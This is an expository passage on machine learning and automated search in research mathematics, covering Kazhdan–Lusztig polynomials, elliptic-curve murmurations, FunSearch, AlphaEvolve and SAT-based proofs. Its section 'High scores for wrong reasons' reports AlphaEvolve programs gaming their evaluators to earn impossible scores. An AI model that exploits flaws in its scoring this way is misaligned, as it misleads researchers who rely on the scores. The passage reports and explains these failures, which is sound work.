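Other mathematicians soon took up the hypercube idea. *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023) used a modified decomposition to prove combinatorial invariance for a class of intervals that goes beyond those starting at the identity permutation. Francesco Brenti had handled those earlier by another method. *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) found a condition on the graph alone that would imply the conjecture for symmetric groups. In May 2026, Zannoni still considered the hypercube approach very promising and extended it a little further in *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions*.

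The results covering the largest intervals came from a different idea, grouping the paths through an interval into families. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance and Weyl groups* (2025) used it to prove the conjecture for all symmetric-group intervals whose top and bottom differ in length by at most 12. The conjecture also covers Coxeter groups, a much larger class of groups generated by reflections. For these groups, *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Barkley, Gaetz and Lam, 2026) showed that an interval's shape determines at least the coefficient of q. As of January 2026, the full conjecture was open even for symmetric groups.

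In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, and one of them claims to prove the conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean formalisation could have problems. According to Goertzen and colleagues, this proof is claimed to have been verified in Lean. Specialists have described it cautiously. In *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities*, Libedinsky (2026) writes that a general proof "has very recently been announced". Caselli and Marietti had nearly finished *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026) when the manuscript appeared, and they defend the value of their approach regardless of "the eventual status of the claimed proof".

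They have good reason to carry on even if the proof is correct, because a proof of invariance shows that the shape determines the polynomial but may not show how to read the polynomial off the shape. Caselli and Marietti give an algorithm that does this for some intervals, including all those whose bottom permutation has length 0 or 1. Libedinsky says the general problem of defining the polynomials directly from the shape is wide open. Combinatorial invariance also doesn't imply that every hypercube decomposition gives the right answer, so the 2021 formula could still fail in some large group. In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) note that a stronger version of the conjecture, the one behind the path families, remains unsettled.

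Libedinsky's own paper is a small example of the difference. He replaced intervals with polytopes (flat-faced solids in any number of dimensions) and conjectured that, for a special family of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, polytopes of the same size and shape give the same polynomial. The language model Claude Fable 5 tested the statement on many cases and then, given little more than the statement, produced a three-page proof. Libedinsky corrected the proof and expanded it to more than twenty pages, constructing the polynomial from the polytope and classifying when two polytopes coincide. He turned a checked result into an explained one, and in doing so added mathematics that the original statement did not contain.

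Language models have also started to do the human part of the 2021 method. In *PatternMiner* (2026), a language model directs the training of small networks and interprets what they learn. One result concerns intervals of length 13, the first length beyond the 2025 theorem. If combinatorial invariance fails there, μ must drop by more than 5 for some pair of permutations in S₁₂ when the same swap simplifies both. Proving that this never happens would settle length 13. The result narrows the search for a counterexample but doesn't explain why there should be none.

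### A wave in the averages of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of a certain kind of cubic equation in two variables, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists want to know its rational solutions, in which x and y are both fractions. The curve's rank is the number of independent rational solutions needed to generate all the others, leaving aside a finite number of exceptions. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many rational solutions. The curve above has rank 1, and repeatedly combining the solution (0, 0) with itself produces infinitely many more.

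The rank is hard to compute, but it is easy to count solutions when only remainders after division by a prime p matter. For p = 3, the right-hand side x³ − x is 0 for every x, and the left-hand side is 0 for y = 0 and y = 2. That gives 3 × 2 = 6 solutions, plus one conventional "point at infinity", for a total of 7. The number aₚ compares this count with p + 1, roughly the number one would expect:

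aₚ = p + 1 − (number of points)

Here a₃ = 4 − 7 = −3. In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer found by computer that curves of high rank tend to have extra points for many primes, so their aₚ tend to be negative. Their conjecture about this is still unproved.

It was therefore natural to ask whether a machine-learning program could predict the rank from a list of aₚ values. As *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) recounts, such programs worked surprisingly well, and this prompted Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov to look at the numbers directly. In 2022 they grouped curves by rank and by conductor, a whole number that records the primes at which a curve behaves badly (37 for the curve above). For each prime they took a plain average:

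fᵣ(p) = (1/|S|) · Σ aₚ(E), summed over all curves E in S

where S is the set of curves with rank r and conductor between two fixed bounds.

Surprisingly, the averages for each rank rise and fall as p grows, instead of leaning steadily one way. The average for rank 0 starts above the average for rank 1, and then the two cross repeatedly. He and his colleagues called these waves murmurations, after the shifting shapes of starling flocks. Alex Cowan's *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) singles out a second property, that the pattern stays the same when the primes and the conductors are scaled together. With conductors ten times larger, the same wave appears at primes ten times larger.

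Further computations, especially by Andrew Sutherland, showed that the pattern also appears in other families of objects. They also suggested replacing the rank with the root number ε. The aₚ of a curve combine into its L-function, which has a mirror symmetry up to a sign, and ε is that sign, +1 or −1. The conjecture of Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer implies that ε is +1 if the rank is even and −1 if it is odd, and the direction of the wave seems to depend only on whether the rank is even or odd. Averaging ε · aₚ over all the curves therefore captures both waves at once and doesn't require computing any ranks.

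### Zubrilina's theorem and the quarter circle

Nina Zubrilina proved the first major case in 2023, for modular forms. A modular form is a highly symmetric function with its own coefficients aₚ and root number, as well as a weight and a level. The modularity theorem matches every elliptic curve of conductor N with a form of weight 2 and level N that has the same aₚ. But most forms of weight 2 don't match any elliptic curve, because their coefficients are not all rational.

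The larger family is easier to handle because of trace formulas. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, so one can find the sum without finding the eigenvalues. Similarly, a trace formula gives the sum of ε · aₚ over all forms of level N without finding any of the forms. The result is mostly a sum of class numbers, which count certain quadratic expressions. The sum includes one class number for each whole number r with r²N² < 4pN, and its typical size is proportional to √(4pN − r²N²), which equals N · √(4y − r²) with y = p/N. The number of forms is also roughly proportional to N, so dividing by it cancels N and leaves only the ratio y. This explains why the pattern stays the same when primes and conductors grow together.

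Zubrilina's theorem averages over squarefree levels (those not divisible by any square above 1) in a short interval starting at X. As X grows, the average of ε · aₚ approaches a definite function of y = p/X. For weight 2 this function is

M(y) = D · [A√y + B · Σ c(r)√(4y − r²) − πy], summed over whole numbers r from 1 to 2√y

where A, B, D and the c(r) are explicit positive numbers.

Geometrically, M(y) is proportional to the error in approximating the area of a quarter circle by strips of width 1. The quarter circle has radius 2√y and area πy, and its height at distance r from the centre is √(4y − r²). The sum adds these heights at r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights B · c(r) that average to 1, while A√y stands for half a strip at r = 0. The last term subtracts the true area. The error changes sign as the circle grows and new strips enter. If all the weights were exactly 1, the error would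 be about +0.13 at y = 0.36 and −0.41 at y = 1.

In *Variations on murmurations*, Martin (2025) lists proofs for other families, as does Cowan. These families include Dirichlet characters (simpler periodic functions on the whole numbers), modular forms of growing weight, and Maass forms (less regular relatives of modular forms). Martin also reports new variants of the pattern, mostly from numerical evidence.

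Elliptic curves themselves are harder. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that rigorous work has concentrated on modular forms and their relatives because they have trace formulas. Cowan derived a kind of murmuration for elliptic curves ordered by height, a measure of the size of the coefficients in their equations, but his result depends on unproved conjectures about L-functions. The original experiments ordered curves by conductor instead, and in a 2025 revision he wrote that there was not even a heuristic prediction for them. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*, from late 2026, says that nobody has yet proved an explicit formula for the wave in elliptic curves.

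### Where the explanations came from

In both cases the explanation came quickly once people found an object that existing theory could handle. Williamson and his colleagues published their theorem in the same year as the pattern, using geometry that Kazhdan and Lusztig had connected to these polynomials in 1980. Zubrilina's proof came about a year and a half after the first murmurations paper and used a trace formula, a tool that dates from the 1950s. Both proofs rely on information that the original question leaves out. The hypercube theorem uses the labels on the permutations, and the murmuration theorem uses all the modular forms of a given level, including the many that match no elliptic curve.

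The machine contributed more to the discovery about symmetric groups than to the one about elliptic curves. Attribution directed Williamson to a class of swaps he had no prior reason to single out, and even Davis agreed that this project needed a network. For murmurations, machine learning mainly gave people a reason to look. A plain average reveals the wave, and number theorists have had large tables of elliptic curves for decades, so somebody could have plotted it much earlier.

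Both patterns can be described with concepts that people understand. A hypercube decomposition has a short definition, and people have used it in new proofs without the network. Mathematicians have found murmurations in many families and proved several of them by standard methods. This supports the idea that machine-found patterns converge on ideas people can share, but the sample is biased. The researchers chose problems where experts already suspected a relation or a known conjecture predicted one. Also, when a network predicts well but nobody gets an idea from it, the work rarely leads to a paper.

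## Searching for constructions by writing programs: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The neural networks in the knot and permutation projects pointed to a pattern, and people then had to find the formula. Other programs produce a finished object, such as a record-sized set of points with no three in a line. A short program can usually check that such an object meets every condition, but the object can be much harder to understand, since it may consist of thousands of numbers in no apparent order. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a system that searches for a short program to generate the object. People can sometimes understand such a program even when they see no pattern in the object itself.

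### Cap sets by hand

FunSearch's best-known results concern cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of n digits that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero. To add vectors, we add the digits in each position and keep only the remainder after division by 3. Geometrically, no three vectors in a cap set lie on a line, if a line that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other.

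For n = 2 there are nine vectors, which form a 3 × 3 grid. The vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11 are a cap set, because any three of them add up to 11, 12, 21 or 22, none of which is 00. No cap set has five vectors. The grid has 12 lines, three parallel ones in each of four directions. If no line contained more than two of the five vectors, the three lines in each direction would contain 2, 2 and 1 of them. Each direction would then have two pairs of vectors that share a line, which makes eight pairs in total. But five vectors form ten pairs, and every pair lies on a line.

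Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. In dimension 8 there are 6,561 vectors and far too many subsets to try them all.

### How FunSearch works

The researchers first write a skeleton, a program that is complete except for one function. For cap sets, the missing function gives each vector a priority. The skeleton then goes through the vectors from highest to lowest priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line with two vectors already chosen. The output is always a valid cap set, but its size depends on the priorities.

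In dimension 2 the priorities make no difference, because three points that are not in a line rule out only three others, which always leaves room for a fourth. In higher dimensions the priorities matter a great deal. FunSearch starts with a function that gives every vector the same priority. If the skeleton then takes the vectors in dictionary order, it ends up with the 2ⁿ vectors that contain no 2. In dimension 8 that is 256 vectors, while the record before FunSearch was 496.

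From this starting point, FunSearch repeats four steps:

1. It picks two functions from a stored population, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt in order of score, followed by the heading of a new version.
2. A language model completes the new version.
3. An evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and records the size of the cap set. It discards functions that crash, run too long or give an invalid result.
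4. Functions that pass join the population.

The population consists of separate "islands". Every so often FunSearch empties the worst half of them and restarts each with a copy of a good function from a surviving island. This keeps the population varied, so the search is less likely to get stuck on one early success.

The results took around a million samples from Codey, a fast Google model that had no special training on these problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that the model used much context about the problem. They regard it as a source of varied, syntactically valid programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea, from which the evaluator selects the improvements.

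### What people found in the winning code

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 vectors. The winning function is a few dozen lines of Python. Part of it changes a vector's priority depending on whether an entry equals the one at the same position counted from the other end. Romera-Paredes and colleagues called such a match a reflection and used it to rewrite the set by hand as four families of 128 vectors.

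One family contains the vectors without a zero in which at least two of the three mirrored pairs match. With the positions numbered 0 to 7, these pairs are 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. Exactly half of the 2⁸ = 256 vectors without a zero belong to this family. The other families have four or five non-zero entries in positions taken from explicit lists. The whole set also resembles the Hill cap, the optimal set of 112 vectors in dimension 6.

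The researchers claim only "a degree of understanding" of this set, which seems right. People can now describe the set without running the program, but the lists of positions still look arbitrary, and the description doesn't explain why the total is 512 or show whether a larger set exists.

Reading the code was more useful for the related question of how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. If cₙ is the largest size in dimension n, the capacity C is the least upper bound of cₙ^(1/n) over all n. Joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another gives a cap set in the combined dimension, so any single cap set gives a lower bound on C. The four vectors in dimension 2 give 4^(1/2) = 2, and the Hill cap gives 112^(1/6), about 2.196. The new set of 512 gives only about 2.181, so it doesn't improve the bound.

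The best lower bounds use admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets more efficiently. The vectors in an admissible set again have entries 0, 1 and 2, and they all have the same number of non-zero entries, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three of the vectors must also have some position where their entries, in some order, are (0, 1, 2), (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, 2).

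FunSearch found a new admissible set of 792 vectors with 12 entries each, seven of them non-zero. This raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the winning function compared each entry with the ones four and eight places before it, which sorts the 12 positions into four triples (0, 4, 8; 1, 5, 9; and so on). They then checked the set and found that rotating the entries within any one triple leaves it unchanged, a symmetry FunSearch had not been set up to look for.

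They then searched only for sets with symmetries of this kind. With four triples, including one vector means including up to 3⁴ = 81, so the search has far fewer choices to make and can find larger sets. It found a set of 3,003 vectors with 15 entries, which gives 2.2194, and one of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries, which gives 2.2202. The larger set has more than five million digits when written out. Nobody would find a symmetry by reading through them, but a reader can see the comparisons with earlier positions in a few lines of code.

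The search method may partly explain the symmetry. Symmetric solutions are rare, but FunSearch favours short programs, and symmetric sets take less information to specify. Language models trained on human code also tend to write code the way people do. So the readable answer is weaker evidence than it first seems that any good searcher would reach the same idea.

Ernest Davis, the critic of the knot project, called the excitement unwarranted and the contribution to mathematics "not unusually great" in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). Raising the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202 closed about 0.4 per cent of the gap to the best upper bound, 2.756, which supports his second point. The general method was also old. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that the improved bound still came from finding a single finite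 object and using it in a construction similar to one from 2004.

In *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), Tyrrell calculated that this construction, using his six-dimensional building blocks, could never give a bound above 124^(1/6), about 2.233, even if every conceivable admissible set existed. He did not expect a computer search for more admissible sets to raise the bound much, and so far he has been right. *X-evolve* (2025), which also combines a language model with evolutionary search, found a set of 1,270,863 vectors that raised the bound from 2.2202 to 2.2203.

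Online bin packing, a practical problem, shows the value of readable code better. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately. The usual "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Several of FunSearch's functions follow that rule only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise tend to choose a bin with more room. This avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, one such function used 0.03 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 per cent for best fit. The strategy takes one sentence to state and another to justify, so this result did reach "explained".

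### Matrix multiplication schemes as tables of coefficients

The usual way to multiply two complex numbers a + bi and c + di takes four multiplications of real numbers: ac, bd, ad and bc. Three are enough, because ad and bc are needed only as a sum, which equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a similar saving for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. His scheme multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so using the scheme on the blocks, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

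In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind researchers turned the search for such schemes into a single-player game for a system called AlphaTensor. A three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple tensor that stands for one multiplication, and the aim is to reach zero in as few moves as possible. A finished game gives a list of coefficients that anyone can check by expanding the products.

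AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, later found a scheme that multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* calls this AlphaEvolve's most striking achievement, because 49 had been the record for general number systems since Strassen. Applied repeatedly to blocks, the scheme multiplies N × N matrices in roughly N^2.792 steps, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's.

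Each of the scheme's 48 multiplications needs 16 coefficients for each of the two input matrices and 16 for the result. That makes 48 × 48 = 2,304 coefficients, though some may be zero. AlphaEvolve also wrote programs, but here the programs searched for the coefficients. Reading one of these programs may show how the search went, but not why 48 multiplications are enough.

Researchers have since made some sense of these tables. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a scheme for the 4 × 4 case that doesn't need complex numbers. It also examines an AlphaEvolve scheme with complex coefficients that multiplies a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix in 63 multiplications. The researchers used the scheme's symmetries to find a change of coordinates, with some coordinates multiplied by i, that makes every coefficient a fraction. The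 complex coefficients therefore came from the choice of coordinates. The reworked schemes still don't show why 48 multiplications are enough for the 4 × 4 case, or whether fewer would do.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

FunSearch evolves one function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. AlphaEvolve also uses stronger language models and needs thousands of samples instead of the millions FunSearch needs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev and three colleagues, including the analysts Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.

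AlphaEvolve has been used in two modes. In search mode, each evolved program is itself a search procedure. It gets a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of what it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. This often gives better records, but it loses the main advantage of FunSearch, because the final object may come from a chain of procedures that nobody can easily interpret. In generalizer mode, a single program has to produce a good construction for every value of n. This is harder, but the program has to contain something like a general rule. AlphaEvolve was more likely to produce a rule that kept working as n grew when it was given earlier solutions only for small n.

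AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems and improved on several. Some of the matches are weak evidence of discovery. For a classical inequality whose best case is the bell curve, the language model proposed a bell curve almost immediately, which the researchers attributed to the model recognising and recalling the inequality. AlphaEvolve clearly failed on a problem of Paul Erdős about sequences of +1 and −1. The longest valid sequence has 1,160 terms, but AlphaEvolve had reached only 200 when progress slowed, and 380 after the researchers suggested a type of sequence to try. It also found no counterexamples to several well-known conjectures.

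Hints from experts almost always made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people a long time to work out. They doubted it was the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

### High scores for wrong reasons

Sometimes a program got a high score without solving the problem, because the evaluator can only reward what it measures. Georgiev and colleagues describe this "cheating phenomenon" in their conclusions but give no figure for how often it happened.

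One example is the problem of finding the lowest possible triangle density of a large graph for each edge density. Edge density is the fraction of pairs of points that are joined, and triangle density is the fraction of triples that form triangles. The researchers already knew the answer, a curve that Alexander Razborov had proved correct, and wanted to see if AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. They asked it for 100 graphs, plotted each graph's two densities as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and rewarded a smaller area under the lines.

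Soon the area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible for a correct answer. The curve bulges upwards between certain points, and a straight line between two of them passes below it. For example, one point represents graphs with edge density 1/2 and no triangles, and another represents graphs with edge density 2/3 and triangle density 2/9. At edge density 0.6, the line between them is at 0.133, but the true minimum is about 0.142. AlphaEvolve's programs had placed their points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible. The researchers replaced the lines with a bound that is valid everywhere, and the results then converged to the right curve.

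In the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated its integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve kept producing very irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the estimates were badly wrong.

Researchers can also misread a valid score. One problem asks for a set of N numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime, with few different sums and few different products. In the best known general construction, the larger of these two counts is about N^(3/2). For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that got slightly below that. Deep Think, another Google AI system, analysed the program and found that it built its sets from complex numbers with whole-number parts whose sizes have only small prime factors. The researchers recognised this as similar to a construction from an old paper by Erdős and Endre Szemerédi. This led them to conclude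 that the advantage came from the moderate size of N and would disappear for large N, so they did not claim a general improvement.

### Constructions that people generalised

The best example of a general rule concerns Kakeya sets over finite fields. The points are vectors with entries from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to find one with as few points as possible. This problem is different from the Kakeya conjecture over the real numbers, which OpenAI claims to have proved.

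The nine-point grid from the cap set problem is the case p = 3 in dimension 2. Any seven of its points form a Kakeya set, because the two missing points lie on at most two of the three parallel lines in each direction, which leaves at least one line complete. Six points are never enough, because for any three missing points there is a direction in which they lie on three different parallel lines, so no line in that direction is complete.

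In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found several new constructions. One of them works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 after division by 4 and has at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. The set has a short formula based on square numbers modulo p. The best earlier construction had the same p³ and p² terms, so the improvement is only in the smaller terms. Deep Think then derived a formula for the size and a proof, and AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs, turned the proof into Lean. For this construction, AI systems went all the way from the pattern to a checked theorem.

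In four dimensions people had to do more. Deep Think connected the new construction to elliptic curves, which explains why its size has an irregular part that can grow like p^(3/2). But the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. They also found that, after a simple change of variables, the new set agrees exactly with an earlier human construction outside one three-dimensional subspace. They had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve the paper containing that construction, so this looks like convergence on a human idea, although the language model may have been trained on related work.

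Researchers simplified AlphaEvolve's idea for constructing Nikodym sets and got a better result. A set N is a Nikodym set if every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to N. AlphaEvolve's first attempt in three dimensions used surfaces defined by high-degree polynomials, which were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers switched to surfaces of lower degree and added random choices. Tao (2025) worked this out for every dimension from 3 upwards in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*. In dimension 3, a simple random construction leaves out about 2p² log p points, while Tao's leaves out about 2.44p² log p. Tao calls the final proofs "completely human generated" and credits the AI tools with inspiring the initial ideas.

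Another of Tao's papers came from studying AlphaEvolve's examples rather than its code. Let X and Y be two random whole numbers, which may depend on each other. Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity is. The problem is to find how large the entropy of X − Y can be if X, Y and X + Y each have entropy at most 1. AlphaEvolve improved the best example only in the eighth decimal place. The researchers then asked it for a program that handled hundreds of similar problems, with other combinations of X and Y. The best distributions looked like bell curves restricted to whole numbers, which suggested a general family of examples. Tao proved that the maximum entropy of X + (a/b)Y, with a/b in lowest terms, approaches 2 as a or b grows, and that it falls short of 2 by an amount of order 1/log(2 + |a| + |b|). The examples gave one half of this result, and existing methods were enough to prove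 the other half.

AlphaEvolve also exposed a mistake by the researchers. They were studying inequalities for polynomials whose roots add up to zero, and thought they knew exactly which ones were true. But AlphaEvolve failed to find counterexamples to some inequalities they expected to be false. When they looked at its polynomials, they saw that their argument needed a polynomial whose roots are all real and of equal size, which is impossible when the number of roots is odd, because such roots can't add up to zero. (Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 add up to ±1 or ±3.) They corrected the conjecture to include two new inequalities, and a mathematician named Tang later proved both by a new method.

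In 2026, a conversation with a general-purpose language model produced a similar result. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 on an open problem about splitting all the arrows of a certain network into round trips that each visit every point exactly once. The result is an explicit formula that covers only the cases where the number setting the network's size is odd. In those cases, people can use the formula without running a search.

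### Records without a reason

Many of AlphaEvolve's other records are objects that nobody has explained. The table gives some examples from Georgiev and colleagues.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | What AlphaEvolve produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most balls that can touch a central ball of the same size in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | A list of 593 positions |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.9121 | 2.8945 | An arrangement of 11 cubes |
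| Lowest possible peak when a function overlaps its own mirror image | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | A highly irregular step function |
| How closely such an overlap can resemble a flat block (1 is perfect) | 0.8892 | 0.961 | A step function with 50,000 parts |
| How far differences can outnumber sums in sets of whole numbers | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | A set of 54,265 whole numbers |

For the lowest peak, Damek Davis tried a range of other optimisation methods and couldn't improve on AlphaEvolve's function. The researchers suspect that the irregular shape of the best functions makes these problems difficult for traditional methods. If so, there may be no simple idea behind the record. A step function with 50,000 parts may do so well because it has so many parts to adjust, and the researchers expect that adding more would improve it further.

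Other irregular records may only reflect where the search stopped. AlphaEvolve packed 11 hexagons into a larger hexagon more tightly than anyone before, but its arrangement was, surprisingly, not quite symmetric. Johann Schellhorn analysed and refined it. AlphaEvolve also raised the record for sums and differences to 1.1584, but two other groups later reached 1.17305 and 1.173077 with structured mathematical methods closer to the original human constructions.

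*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a search based on OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, to fill tables with zeros and ones. The goal is to fit in as many ones as possible without creating a subtable of a given size, formed from any choice of rows and columns, that contains only ones. In a 3 × 3 table where no two rows and two columns may meet in four ones, the maximum is six, and a short count proves it. The three columns form three pairs, and no pair may have ones together in more than one row. Placing two ones in each row can use each pair once, but seven ones would need at least five pairs. For larger tables, a better example found by search raises the lower bound but doesn't come with a similar proof that more ones are impossible.

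## Proofs by exhaustive search and automated deduction

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can't prove that a record is the best possible, but some older programs can. An equational prover derives new equations from axioms until it reaches the target equation, and a SAT solver rules out every way of meeting a list of yes-or-no conditions. Neither is trained on human writing, so training can't explain any resemblance between their proofs and human ones.

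### The Robbins conjecture

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three axioms are enough for the whole subject. Two of them state that the order and the bracketing of a sum don't matter, and the third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace Huntington's:

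n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

In ordinary logic this means that "x or y" and "x or not y" are together equivalent to x. Neither Robbins nor Huntington could prove the conjecture, and Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on it.

The proof is difficult because it can't assume familiar rules such as n(n(x)) = x. With that rule, it would take three steps. Replacing x with n(x) in Robbins's equation gives n(A) = n(x), where A is the left-hand side of Huntington's equation. Applying n to both sides gives n(n(A)) = n(n(x)), and cancelling the double negations gives A = x, which is Huntington's equation.

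A prover derives new equations from pairs of known ones by substitution and replacement. It looks for values of the variables that make one side of the first equation match part of the second, then replaces that part with the other side of the first and stores the result. William McCune's program EQP also treated sums that differ only in order or bracketing as identical, which saves many steps but allows a huge number of matches. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives the example of matching x + x + x with y + z + u + v, which EQP could do in 1,044,569 ways. A rule of thumb cut these to 139, at the risk of missing a proof.

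*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) recounts that Steve Winker had already proved by hand, with insight from earlier computer searches, that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C), so EQP only had to show that such a pair always exists. It assumed the opposite, that n(x + y) and n(x) always differ, and derived equations until it reached a contradiction. The search took about eight days. Zanardini's (2009) lecture slides, *Computational Logic*, put it at 678,232 seconds and about 18,000 formulas. The proof was short enough for McCune and several other mathematicians to check by hand. McCune also had a second prover, Otter, write out a fully detailed version, which a very simple program then checked.

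Making the proof readable took longer. McCune's journal version, *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, has simpler proofs and replaces Winker's condition with the related one that C + D = C. According to MaRDI, a database of mathematical research, Ingo Dahn published a revision of the computer's solution for human readers. Louis Kauffman redrew the equations with nested boxes instead of the letter n to see what each step did. *Using Mathematica to Understand the Computer Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (Fitelson, 1998) used algebra software for the same purpose. *Robbins Algebra* (Veroff, 2002) replaced the chain of separate lemmas with a single derivation of Huntington's equation, again found with Otter.

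People can therefore follow the proof, but it is less clear that they can explain it. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, every proof known in 2000 was still based on EQP's. The rewritten versions don't seem to offer a reason short enough to remember for why Robbins's equation is sufficient.

### From a colouring question to a certificate

A SAT (satisfiability) problem is to decide whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that a formula comes out true. Many questions about colourings have this form. One example is whether the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour (a and b may be equal). For n = 4, colouring 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue works.

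For n = 5, let the variable xᵢ be true if the number i is red. Each sum then gives two conditions, called clauses. For 2 + 3 = 5 they are

(x₂ or x₃ or x₅) and (not x₂ or not x₃ or not x₅)

which rule out three blues and three reds. There are six sums with numbers up to 5, so the formula has 12 clauses.

A solver guesses a value and follows the consequences. Suppose 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 must be blue because 1 + 4 = 5, but also red because 2 + 3 = 5. This contradiction rules out the guess, so the solver adds the clause "not x₁" to the formula. If 1 is blue, the same chain with the colours swapped also fails, so no valid colouring exists.

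A certificate is a file that lists the clauses a solver added, ending with a contradiction. In this example it has two lines, "not x₁" and the contradiction. A checker takes each line, assumes the opposite, and follows the forced consequences until they contradict each other, so the check doesn't depend on how the solver found the line. The usual format, DRAT, also allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. A certificate can therefore include a symmetry argument such as "swapping the colours changes nothing, so let 1 be red".

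Hard problems need a further technique, cube-and-conquer. One program splits the problem into cases, called cubes, each fixing the values of some variables. To choose which variable to split on, it tries both values and measures how much each simplifies the formula. A second solver, which is faster when a short refutation exists, then finishes each case. The certificate must also show that the cases cover every possibility.

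### Pythagorean triples up to 7,825

Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer to a similar question: can all the whole numbers be coloured with two colours so that no triple with a² + b² = c² has a single colour? Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Until then, nobody knew whether there was a limit.

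The formula for 7,825 has 18,944 clauses, two for each triple. Deleting triples that can't cause a problem reduces this to 14,672. If a number belongs to only one triple, you can delete that triple, because you can colour the number last and choose a colour that keeps the triple mixed. Each deletion may leave other numbers in only one triple, so you can repeat the step. The researchers also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number in the most triples, because swapping the two colours throughout a valid colouring leaves it valid.

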